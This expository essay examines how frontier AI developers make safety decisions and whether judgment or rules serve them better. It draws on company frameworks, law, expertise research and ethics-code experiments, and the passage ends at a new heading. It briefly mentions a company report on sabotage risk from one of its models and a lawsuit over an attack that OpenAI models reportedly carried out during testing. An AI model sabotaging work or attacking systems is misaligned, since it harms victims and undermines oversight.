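# Professional Ethics and Judgment Training for AI Developers' Safety Decisions

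## Which safety decisions AI developers make and who makes them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. At several points in each model's life, people at these companies have to decide whether it is safe enough for the next step. A safety decision is any choice by a developer that changes the risk a model poses, such as training, testing, releasing, restricting or withdrawing it. Written rules settle part of each decision and leave the rest to the discretion of the person or body making it. Professional judgment is the trained ability to use that discretion well.

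Older occupations have long tried to produce this ability in their members, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. A profession is an occupation, such as medicine, whose members do work that outsiders cannot easily check and accept special training and shared duties in return. A code of ethics is a written statement of those duties. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, for example, engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". A licence is a legal permit to do the work. A doctor may not practise without one, and a medical board can take it away. A checklist is a short list of things to confirm before going on, as when a surgical team confirms the patient's name, the operation and the site before the first cut. A compliance framework is a larger set of written requirements, records and audits, such as a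 bank's controls against money laundering.

In the United States, nobody needs a licence to train or release a frontier model, though there are proposals to change that. The companies set their own rules in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company is rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April 2026. All three companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, at which the company must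 provide stronger safeguards.

### From the training run to withdrawal

When a large new model is partway through reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, someone at the company has to decide whether the run should continue. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. It commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical model must meet the same requirement during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". In September 2026 OpenAI proposed stricter early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally that documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that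 the risk is acceptable, like those that nuclear and aviation engineers write. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a rule that could stop a run.

At Anthropic, the decision goes through the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and whose duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic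 must match their protections before proceeding. Outside these situations, it would "strongly consider pausing". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy contained a firmer promise to pause. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that promise.

Engineers and evaluation staff design the tests for dangerous capabilities, and they make their choices before any executive sees a result. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out of the model, which the field calls elicitation. Testers can let the model reason step by step before answering, or take many answers and keep the best one. If they do neither, they may underestimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) reports that an October 2024 review found some of its tests had lacked these two techniques, though the company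 judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Earlier versions of the policy set numerical requirements, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic has since replaced the numbers with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", so an engineer now has to estimate how hard a would-be bioterrorist would try to elicit the ability.

Someone must then interpret the test results, which are often ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Six months later OpenAI faced a similar problem in deciding whether a model named Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI's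 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company concluded overnight, from a few days of test results and expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. The domains and policies differ, so the two cases do not show which company was more careful. They do show that developers must judge who bears the burden of proof, because test scores cannot settle that question. A team that must show a model is dangerous can reach the opposite verdict from a team that must show it is safe, even with the same data.

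If a model may be dangerous, the company has to decide which safeguards are enough. At OpenAI, this question goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal safety leaders from several departments. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, doing more evaluation, or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In September 2024, the company announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

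Anthropic's release procedure is the most explicit of the three. Experts on its staff assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the report goes to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors, are normally told of the decision afterwards. However, they must approve the report themselves if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Such an analysis argues that the model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the analysis plays a major role. Since the RSO makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", the RSO presumably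 decides this too, even though the exception limits the RSO's own authority.

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its risk assessments as ending in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal governance body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. A critical review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

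The companies have written least about the last decision, whether to withdraw a model already on sale. OpenAI commits to reassessing safeguards after release. Anthropic must publish a new Risk Report every three to six months and revisit some earlier decisions in it, but its policy does not specify any finding that would require it to withdraw a released model.

Someone who chooses the test prompts, or writes the summary that the chief executive reads, may influence a safety decision more than their formal authority suggests. Junior staff at Anthropic also have one formal power. Anyone there can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and at least one of the people who can receive the report is an executive who does not answer to the RSO.

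### What the texts fix and what they leave open

The companies are fairly precise about procedure but vague about how much risk is too much. Anthropic must share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and it asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. Roughly once a year, it pays a third party to check whether it followed the policy, a check that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The auditor can therefore establish that the right people read a report on time, but not whether they were right to approve it. Outside reviewers must comment on that only in some cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions. Whether redactions are significant is left to "the judgment of the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT".

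Numerical thresholds still require judgment. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, if developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81. But whether the rate has doubled depends on the baseline. If progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools and the tools merely kept it steady, AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, while the observed rate would not have changed. Anthropic considered this case in July 2026 and decided that it would not count as crossing the threshold. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", three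 months after it had already had to clarify what doubling referred to. Even with the arithmetic settled, someone still has to judge whether it is "plausible" that AI caused a substantial part of the speed-up.

Anthropic's history suggests why the companies do not simply write tighter rules. Its first policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In 2024 the staff technically breached the policy by finishing one round three days late, because they had used the time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic says this made the evaluations better. The company then lengthened the interval to six months and concluded that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility" into its policies. The current version is more flexible still. It describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make instead of listing the exact controls that future models will need, because Anthropic found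 such lists "overly rigid".

That may well be the right lesson, but a company that found its own rules inconvenient would draw the same one, and three days is a small sample. A reader who sees only the published log cannot tell whether this was a sensible exception or the start of a pattern.

### What outside rules add

Two sets of public rules now supplement the companies' own. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers them a way to show that they meet those duties. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. According to the same overview, the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by recalling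 a model. This gives an outside body power over withdrawal, the area where the companies' own texts are weakest.

The Code's safety chapter deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. According to a summary by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, signatories may go ahead with a release only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels. Each signatory writes its own framework for keeping its risks acceptable, so it must judge for itself what level is acceptable. Signatories also assign clear responsibility for managing risks and give the people who hold it adequate resources.

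The third part, Measure 8.3, is unusual because it commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". CSET and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, report examples that include leaders who set the tone, room for staff to challenge decisions, and reporting channels that people use. Staff who assess risks should also have incentives and enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions. These provisions cover the conditions under which people make decisions rather than what to decide in a given case, so they bring the Code closer to professional ethics than a table of thresholds would.

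California's narrower law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework or face civil penalties. It sets no level of risk above which a company may not release a model. Instead, it makes a company's own published promises legally binding, at least until the company amends them. This may give the lawyers who help write a framework a reason to prefer vague words like "sufficiently".

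Companies have responded by keeping legal compliance documents separate from their own safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to the California and EU rules, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Companies face legal pressure from other laws too. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack that its models had carried out during testing, he relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

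### Weak and strong discretion

"The Model of Rules" (1967), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, distinguishes senses of discretion that help describe more exactly what freedom AI developers have. Dworkin was writing about judges, but he illustrates the distinction with a sergeant. If a lieutenant orders the sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense. He has to use judgment, because experience has no agreed measure, but he can get the answer wrong. If the order is to take any five men, he has discretion in the strong sense, because no standard in the order binds his choice. People can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but they cannot say that he disobeyed. Dworkin also noted a second weak sense, in which an official has discretion because nobody has the authority to review and reverse the decision.

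People who apply a safety framework have weak discretion. "Sufficiently minimized" is vague, like "most experienced", but someone who approved a release while believing the safeguards inadequate would still have broken the rule. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO have weak discretion in both senses over most Risk Reports, since they apply a standard and make the final determination. A standard this loose constrains them less when nobody routinely overturns their decisions, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. If experts could never agree that a particular safeguard was insufficient, the standard would not constrain anyone. But they can sometimes agree. For example, nobody would consider a classifier a sufficient barrier if testers could get around it in an afternoon.

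Whoever writes the framework has strong discretion, or something close to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. No outside standard specifies where to put a threshold or how much risk a given benefit can justify, and SB 53 and the EU Code constrain that choice only lightly. The same chief executive may therefore have weak discretion when applying a standard but near-strong discretion when proposing a looser one.

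The difference matters for training. Where a standard binds, some applications of it are better than others, so there is in principle something to learn. It is an empirical question whether education, supervised practice, codes of ethics, oaths or licences can make AI developers better at deciding what the rules leave open. Another question is how checklists and compliance frameworks affect judgment, and under what conditions. They may support it by making sure that nobody forgets the obvious. They may also lead people to stop using it and do only what the rule requires, an effect known as displacement.

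## When judgment can be learned and when fixed rules do better

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how far people can learn to judge well, and how much organisations should rely on trained judgment. Some describe experts as people who begin by following rules and eventually work without them. Others have compared experts with simple formulas and found that the formulas usually do at least as well. Both sides have good evidence, partly because they have studied different kinds of work.

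### Learning by practice

The oldest developed case for cultivating judgment is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle used the word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability, gained by practice and reflection, to see what a situation requires and do it. He observed that young people can be good at geometry but are not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases, which people get to know only through experience. He also held that people develop good character the way they learn a craft, becoming just by doing just things as a builder learns by building.

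Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at reaching whatever goal a person has. A clever executive can argue very well for a launch that should not happen. Aristotle also thought that every general law fits some cases badly because its author could not foresee everything. In those cases, a good judge corrects the law by asking what the lawmaker would have wanted, much as builders on Lesbos measured curved stone with a flexible lead ruler. This is the classical argument for a waiver, a decision to proceed despite a rule that requires stopping. It supports stopping equally well when the rule would allow a release.

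Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, applied this tradition to AI developers. He grouped the principles that recur in AI ethics guidelines and derived four basic virtues from them, which are justice, honesty, responsibility and care. He argued that an honest engineer will tend to disclose a system's faults without a rule that demands it. He added prudence, or practical wisdom, and fortitude, because well-meaning people often act badly under unnoticed psychological pressures. He also cited studies in which professors of ethics behaved no better than other people, so knowing about ethics is evidently not enough. But Hagendorff argued that virtue leads to safer products without measuring the link. His four basic virtues also concern motive, and an engineer who cares a great deal about bioterrorism may still be unable to tell whether a safeguard will hold.

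Donald Schön of MIT gave a fuller account of the skill in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He argued that professionals first have to decide what the problem is, rather than simply applying science to problems they are given. When they try something and get an unexpected result, they change their view of the problem while still working on it, which Schön called reflection-in-action. He thought students could learn this the way architects do, by working on designs while an experienced teacher comments on each attempt.

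Testing an AI model gives evaluators many chances to reflect. If a model does badly on a biology test, a reflective evaluator will wonder whether the model lacks the knowledge or the prompt was poor, and will rewrite the prompt to find out rather than simply record the score.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how such a skill develops in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice follows rules that require no understanding of the situation, like a learner driver who changes gear at a fixed speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues learned from experience, such as the sound of the engine. A competent performer chooses a plan and begins to feel responsible for how it turns out. A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do, while an expert usually sees both at once. If this is right, learning starts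 with rules, and experts who have to go back to them will perform worse.

If experts cannot fully explain how they know things, a reviewer who senses that an AI model is unsafe and a colleague who senses that it is safe will both have little to write in a company's risk report. The Dreyfus brothers' model of expertise also describes people who did become experts, without estimating how many drivers or doctors stay at the same level for twenty years. An observer has no easy way to tell an expert from someone who is merely confident. The brothers drew many of their examples from activities like chess and driving, where mistakes tend to show quickly.

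### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked which kinds of work produce real skill and which produce only confidence. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions served them well. They expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed.

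Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to compare options. They usually thought of only one option, where he had expected them to weigh two. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Other researchers interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain how at first, but by going through particular cases with them, the researchers identified the signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A later project confirmed the findings at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses.

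Kahneman's early experience was different. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he used field tests and an interview to assess candidates for officer training, and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he remained confident in his judgment.

Kahneman and Klein explain the contrast by citing the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The expert notices a cue and remembers what it means. This can work only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next, and the expert has had a good chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". For example, a burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse,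 but public information gives almost no sign of how a particular share will perform, because traders have already factored that information into the price.

Cues can be valid without being certain. Poker players lose many good bets and still improve. But long-range political forecasting seems to offer so little to learn from that highly educated experts in one large study did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

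The psychologist Robin Hogarth described environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience as "wicked." He gave the example of an early twentieth-century physician who kept correctly predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each prediction by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease he predicted.

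Kahneman and Klein think that even real experts are usually expert in only part of their job, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People can feel just as confident outside their expertise, so they may not notice when they have left it. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this, perhaps because they faced direct consequences for their errors. Engineers and weather forecasters typically refused to judge matters outside their field.

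### Which safety decisions meet the conditions

Reading evaluation results probably comes closest to the conditions in which people can learn good judgment. Evaluators do it often, and some of their mistakes come to light within weeks. A second team may find a better prompt and get a much higher score, or outside testers may bypass a safeguard that the evaluators thought was solid. A company could make this feedback more regular by asking evaluators to write down, before the second team starts, how much higher they expect the score to go. It could then show them how far off they were, roughly as a blood test shows a nurse whether a judgment was right.

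Still, new models replace old ones quickly, so a sign that was informative in one generation may mean little in the next. Testing can also become wicked in Hogarth's sense, meaning that its feedback misleads. A team that believes a model is weak may not try very hard to draw out its abilities, and may then take the low score as confirmation. The team could not detect this mistake from the score alone, just as scores alone would not have shown the gaps in elicitation that Anthropic's October 2024 review found.

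Decisions to release a model are less frequent, and the feedback is one-sided. A company that stops a release never learns what would have happened. If it goes ahead and hears of no harm, the model may have been safe, but it may also be that nobody has tried to misuse it yet, or that somebody has and nobody noticed.

Catastrophic releases meet neither condition. There is no long series of AI catastrophes from which to learn the warning signs. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters whose years of fighting ordinary fires had not prepared them for a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Similarly, an executive who has approved fifteen launches without a disaster knows a lot about ordinary launches but may wrongly feel that this experience helps in judging whether a release could be catastrophic.

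Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas a company may spend weeks on a written argument before a release. Careful reasoning can deal with cases nobody has seen before, which is why engineers write safety cases for reactors that have never melted down. So the two conditions do not rule out good judgment about rare events. But the experts who failed at political forecasting were also free to think carefully, and they did no better than the newspaper readers. Reasoning about a catastrophe still depends on estimates, such as how hard an attacker will try, and the people who supply them have had little chance to check how accurate their estimates are.

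For such cases, Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, a method Klein devised. A team describes its plan and then imagines that it has ended in disaster. Each member takes two minutes to write down why, and the facilitator collects a reason from each person in turn, beginning with the leader. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and they can voice doubts without having to oppose the plan. A premortem before a release would fit easily into AI companies' existing procedures. It would bring out worries that people already have, but it would not make up for a lack of experience on the team.

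### Formulas against experts

When valid cues are weak, a formula often does better than a person. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in 1954 in a review of about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones. The forecasts covered outcomes from success at university to violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

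Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the clinical method from the mechanical method by how each combines data. In the clinical method, people think the data over informally and sometimes discuss them with others, while in the mechanical method a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the answer. By this definition, a committee of senior staff that discusses a set of test scores to reach a recommendation is using the clinical method, however technical the scores are.

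*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest comparison, covering 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Predictions made with fixed formulas or rules were about 10% more accurate on average than those made by clinicians. Kahneman and Klein report that the mechanical method was more accurate in 63 of the studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Switching to a formula would therefore rarely have reduced accuracy, but in nearly half of the studies it would have made no difference.

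Much of the advantage of fixed rules comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he calculated the weights they seemed to give the test's 11 scales, then used those weights to judge new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was modeled on, largely because it removed the day-to-day variation in how that person judged the same case.

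AI developers cannot rely on a formula to decide whether to release a model. Kahneman and Klein list the requirements for building one: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. There is no body of catastrophic releases to draw on, and conditions change with every model. Without past cases to learn from, developers can neither trust their intuition about catastrophic releases nor fit a statistical rule.

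Goldberg's method is a partial exception, because it needs only the judges' past decisions, not their outcomes. A company could calculate the weights its reviewers have given to different test results and compare each new recommendation with the one those weights imply. A large gap would mean that the reviewers had either noticed something special about the case or been inconsistent. The weights would reproduce any bias the reviewers share, so the method would work better as a check on the reviewers than as a replacement for them.

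Meehl himself raised the best objection to relying on formulas. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in 1989, they concluded that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula see too many such exceptions, and that their mistaken corrections outnumber their good ones. An evaluator who knows that a test crashed halfway through has a sound reason to overrule its result, but a product manager who thinks that the test was probably too strict may only be hoping for an exception.

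### What rules and standards cost

The choice between rules and judgment depends on effort as well as accuracy. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive. The lawmaker has to work out a rule only once, whereas under a standard each driver has to judge what speed is excessive, and a court has to decide again in each case.

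How often a rule will be used therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a good rule on how hard to test a model takes 200 hours of staff time to write and 2 hours to apply each time. Under a loose standard, staff instead spend 20 hours each time arguing about what is adequate. The rule saves 18 hours per use, so it saves time overall from the twelfth use (200 ÷ 18 ≈ 11.1). If the technology changes and makes the rule obsolete after five uses, writing it will have taken more time than it saved. This is part of why Anthropic's retreat from numerical requirements for elicitation makes sense.

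Rules also cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Kaplow points out that this depends on how detailed the law is, which is a separate matter from when its content is decided. A rule can be detailed, and its author can write exceptions into it in advance. A developer could, for instance, specify that a failed test does not count if the log shows a software crash. Staff who apply that exception are following the rule, so they don't need permission to waive it.

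Kaplow's analysis and Kahneman and Klein's conditions favor different approaches to the same decisions. Judgment is easiest to learn when decisions come up often and have clear results, but those are also the decisions for which a rule is most worth writing. Rare and unprecedented decisions are poorly suited to both judgment and rules. The example of the neonatal nurses suggests how the two fit together in frequent work. Skilled nurses noticed signs that nobody had written down, researchers wrote them down, and beginners could then learn them. Skilled judgment can thus supply the content of the next rule, while experienced staff move on to the cases that the rule does not cover.

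Kaplow was mainly concerned with laws that a government makes for other people, so his comparison, when applied to rare decisions, omits a conflict of interest that matters for AI companies. A company that writes its own safety framework will later want to launch products under it. If it sets a threshold a year early, it does so before anyone knows which product the threshold will delay or which competitor will be ahead. Setting the threshold early may therefore be quite valuable, even if the threshold turns out to be somewhat crude.

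### Displacement and the reply to it

A rule may also change the people who work under it. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread through British hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor cannot redo a surgeon's work, so she examines the hospital's records and control systems. Organisations respond either by reorganising the work around whatever leaves a good record, or by producing paperwork for the auditor and carrying on as before. In either case, a clean audit can reassure the public even though it is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Anthropic's outside check on procedural compliance has the same limit.

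The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related argument in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She thought targets and reporting duties were drawing doctors, teachers and police officers away from the proper aims of their work and towards whatever officials could count. She also warned that people who expect everything they write to be made public may write less candidly, which is a concern for risk reports. She still wanted professionals to account for their work, but to independent people with the time and experience to assess it.

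Researchers at the University of Oxford who worked on codes of ethics for AI raise the same concern about safety. A code can encourage staff to "work to rule", doing only what its wording requires, and can make ethics look like a task that somebody else has finished. The researchers add that values are hardest to put into words where technology is changing fast and in partly unknown ways, as in AI. Yet they also see good reasons to make particular people responsible for particular issues, because otherwise everyone may assume that someone else is dealing with them.

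Power and O'Neill show how displacement could happen, but neither measured how well professionals judged before and after the auditors arrived. Their work therefore doesn't show how often displacement happens or how much good judgment is lost when it does. Experiments and hospital studies give more direct evidence on these questions. Kahneman and Klein cite one finding, that people who supervise an automatic system become more passive and less vigilant, which also suggests displacement can happen.

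The usual reply is that displacing judgment is a loss only if the judgment was good. Discretion also allows prejudice, inconsistency and pressure from above to affect decisions. Kahneman and Klein write that lending decisions have been faster, cheaper and less subject to improper influence from race or gender since algorithms largely replaced loan officers' impressions of who seemed reliable. Pressure is probably the bigger concern at an AI company. Rules protect people with good judgment from it as much as they restrain others. An engineer who can point to a failed test and a rule that forbids the release is in a much stronger position than one who has to tell the chief executive that, in her judgment, the launch should wait.

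The professionals O'Neill wrote about mostly worked for employers with no great financial interest in a particular answer. A doctor in a public hospital, for example, does not earn more by finding that a patient is healthy. AI developers stand to gain from finding that a model is safe, so her case for trusting professionals applies only partly to them.

### An illustrative example: adding stops and waiving them

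How much discretion helps depends on the direction in which people may use it. In an invented example, developers propose 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. A fixed test stops 7 of the 10 unsafe models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. An unsafe release does 50 units of harm, and a needless delay does 1. The test alone lets 3 unsafe models through and delays 9 safe ones, so the total harm is 3 × 50 + 9 × 1 = 159 units.

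Now the company adds human reviewers. If the reviewers can only add stops, they catch 2 more unsafe models and delay 5 more safe ones. If they can also waive the test's stops, they release 6 of the 9 safe models the test had stopped. But under launch pressure, they also release 3 of the 7 unsafe ones.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Safe models delayed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 3 | 9 | 159 |
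| Reviewers may add stops | 1 | 14 | 64 |
| Reviewers may add and waive stops | 4 | 8 | 208 |
| Reviewers may add and waive stops, and never waive a true alarm | 1 | 8 | 58 |

The reviewers in the last three rows are equally good at finding extra dangers. When they have the power to waive alarms, they do worse than the test alone, although two thirds of their waivers are correct. With perfect waivers the total would be 58, and each true alarm they waive adds 50. One mistake brings the total to 108 and two bring it to 158, just below the test's 159. A third makes it worse than the test alone. Reviewers who may only add stops have a total of 64, so the power to waive improves on that only if they never waive a true alarm.

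This happens because reviewers need much more skill to waive a stop than to add one. An extra stop is worthwhile if the chance that the model is unsafe is more than 1 in 51, or about 2%. The reviewers are wrong in 5 of their 7 extra stops and still save the company 95 units. A waiver is worthwhile only if the reviewer is more than 98% sure that the alarm is false. Of the 16 models that the test stops, 9 are safe, so a reviewer starts at 56% and has to get above 98% using what she knows about the case. Knowing that the test crashed might justify that much confidence, but a general impression that the model is fine would not.

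The costs in the example are weighted towards caution. Stopping all 100 releases would cost only 90, less than using the test alone, and no developer would accept that policy. But the ranking does not depend much on the figure of 50. If an unsafe release costs C, the test alone costs 3C + 9 and the arrangement with waivers costs 4C + 8, so waivers are worse whenever an unsafe release costs more than a needless delay. Allowing reviewers only to add stops costs C + 14, so waivers are worse than that arrangement whenever C is above 2. If the reviewers waived just one true alarm, waivers would be better than only adding stops when C is below 6.

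The number of true alarms that reviewers waive matters more than any other assumption, and launch pressure affects it the most. Reviewers who give in to pressure completely but can only add stops will add none, so the company relies on the test alone, at a cost of 159. If they can waive alarms, they will release all 10 unsafe models, at a cost of 500.

Real companies have both the power to add stops and the power to waive them. A committee of OpenAI's board, for example, can add a stop by delaying a release. The power to waive is less visible because a company that can rewrite its own framework can raise the threshold instead of issuing a formal waiver.

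A company would also have trouble finding out how good its waivers are. Suppose each unsafe model has a one in three chance of causing noticeable harm in its first year. The chance that none of the three wrongly waived models causes noticeable harm that year is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The reviewers would then see no harm from any of the nine waivers and would probably conclude that the test is too strict.

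## Experiments on codes of ethics, oaths and reminders

People who write codes of ethics and oaths hope that others will remember them when an employer or a deadline pushes them to act otherwise. Launch pressure caused most of the harm in the waiver example, so anything that helped reviewers resist it even a little would be valuable. Researchers can test this by giving a code or a reminder to randomly chosen people and comparing their decisions with everyone else's. Because the choice is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the code or the reminder. The experiments below involved software developers, machine-learning engineers and bankers, not frontier AI staff, so it matters what each group had to decide.

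### Showing developers a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional body in computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and describes the current one as a basis for ethical decision making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes decisions. They based 11 vignettes, short scenarios in which people say what they would do, on dilemmas from a programmers' question-and-answer site and an older study of business students. For each vignette, people could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure.

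The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in another tab.

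The vignette closest to a safety decision at an AI company resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the software in diesel cars cut pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) said they would write test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on this or any other vignette, for students or for professionals.

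Murphy-Hill said the team was "unable to find any effect" (NC State University, 2018), which is a weaker claim than saying the code has no effect. For the professionals' answers to the emissions vignette, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from a 13-percentage-point decrease in willingness to cheat to a 24-point increase. The data are therefore evidence against the code halving the 38%, but are consistent with it cutting that figure by a third. With groups this small, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on one vignette only if the code had changed about 27 answers in 100. They might have detected a small but consistent effect by combining each person's 11 answers into a single score, but they tested each vignette separately.

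In some vignettes, the code also had little room to improve decisions. When asked to choose between taking company data home on a personal drive and staying late at the office, 84% of professionals in both groups chose to stay late.

The comparison group had just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to that general message. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew beforehand that the ACM had a code. Most were therefore reading an unfamiliar document for an imaginary employer, and their answers had no consequences. An engineer who had helped write her own company's code might respond differently. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions with a code, and two that found no effect. Researchers publish null results less often, so that count probably makes codes look more effective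 than they are.

A secondary finding may be more useful than the main one. After the vignettes, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), but the study did not randomize who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. Among the 105 professionals, only one mentioned the scandal and 42 said they would write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see the parallels between their own decisions and notorious cases.

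### Reminding engineers about bias

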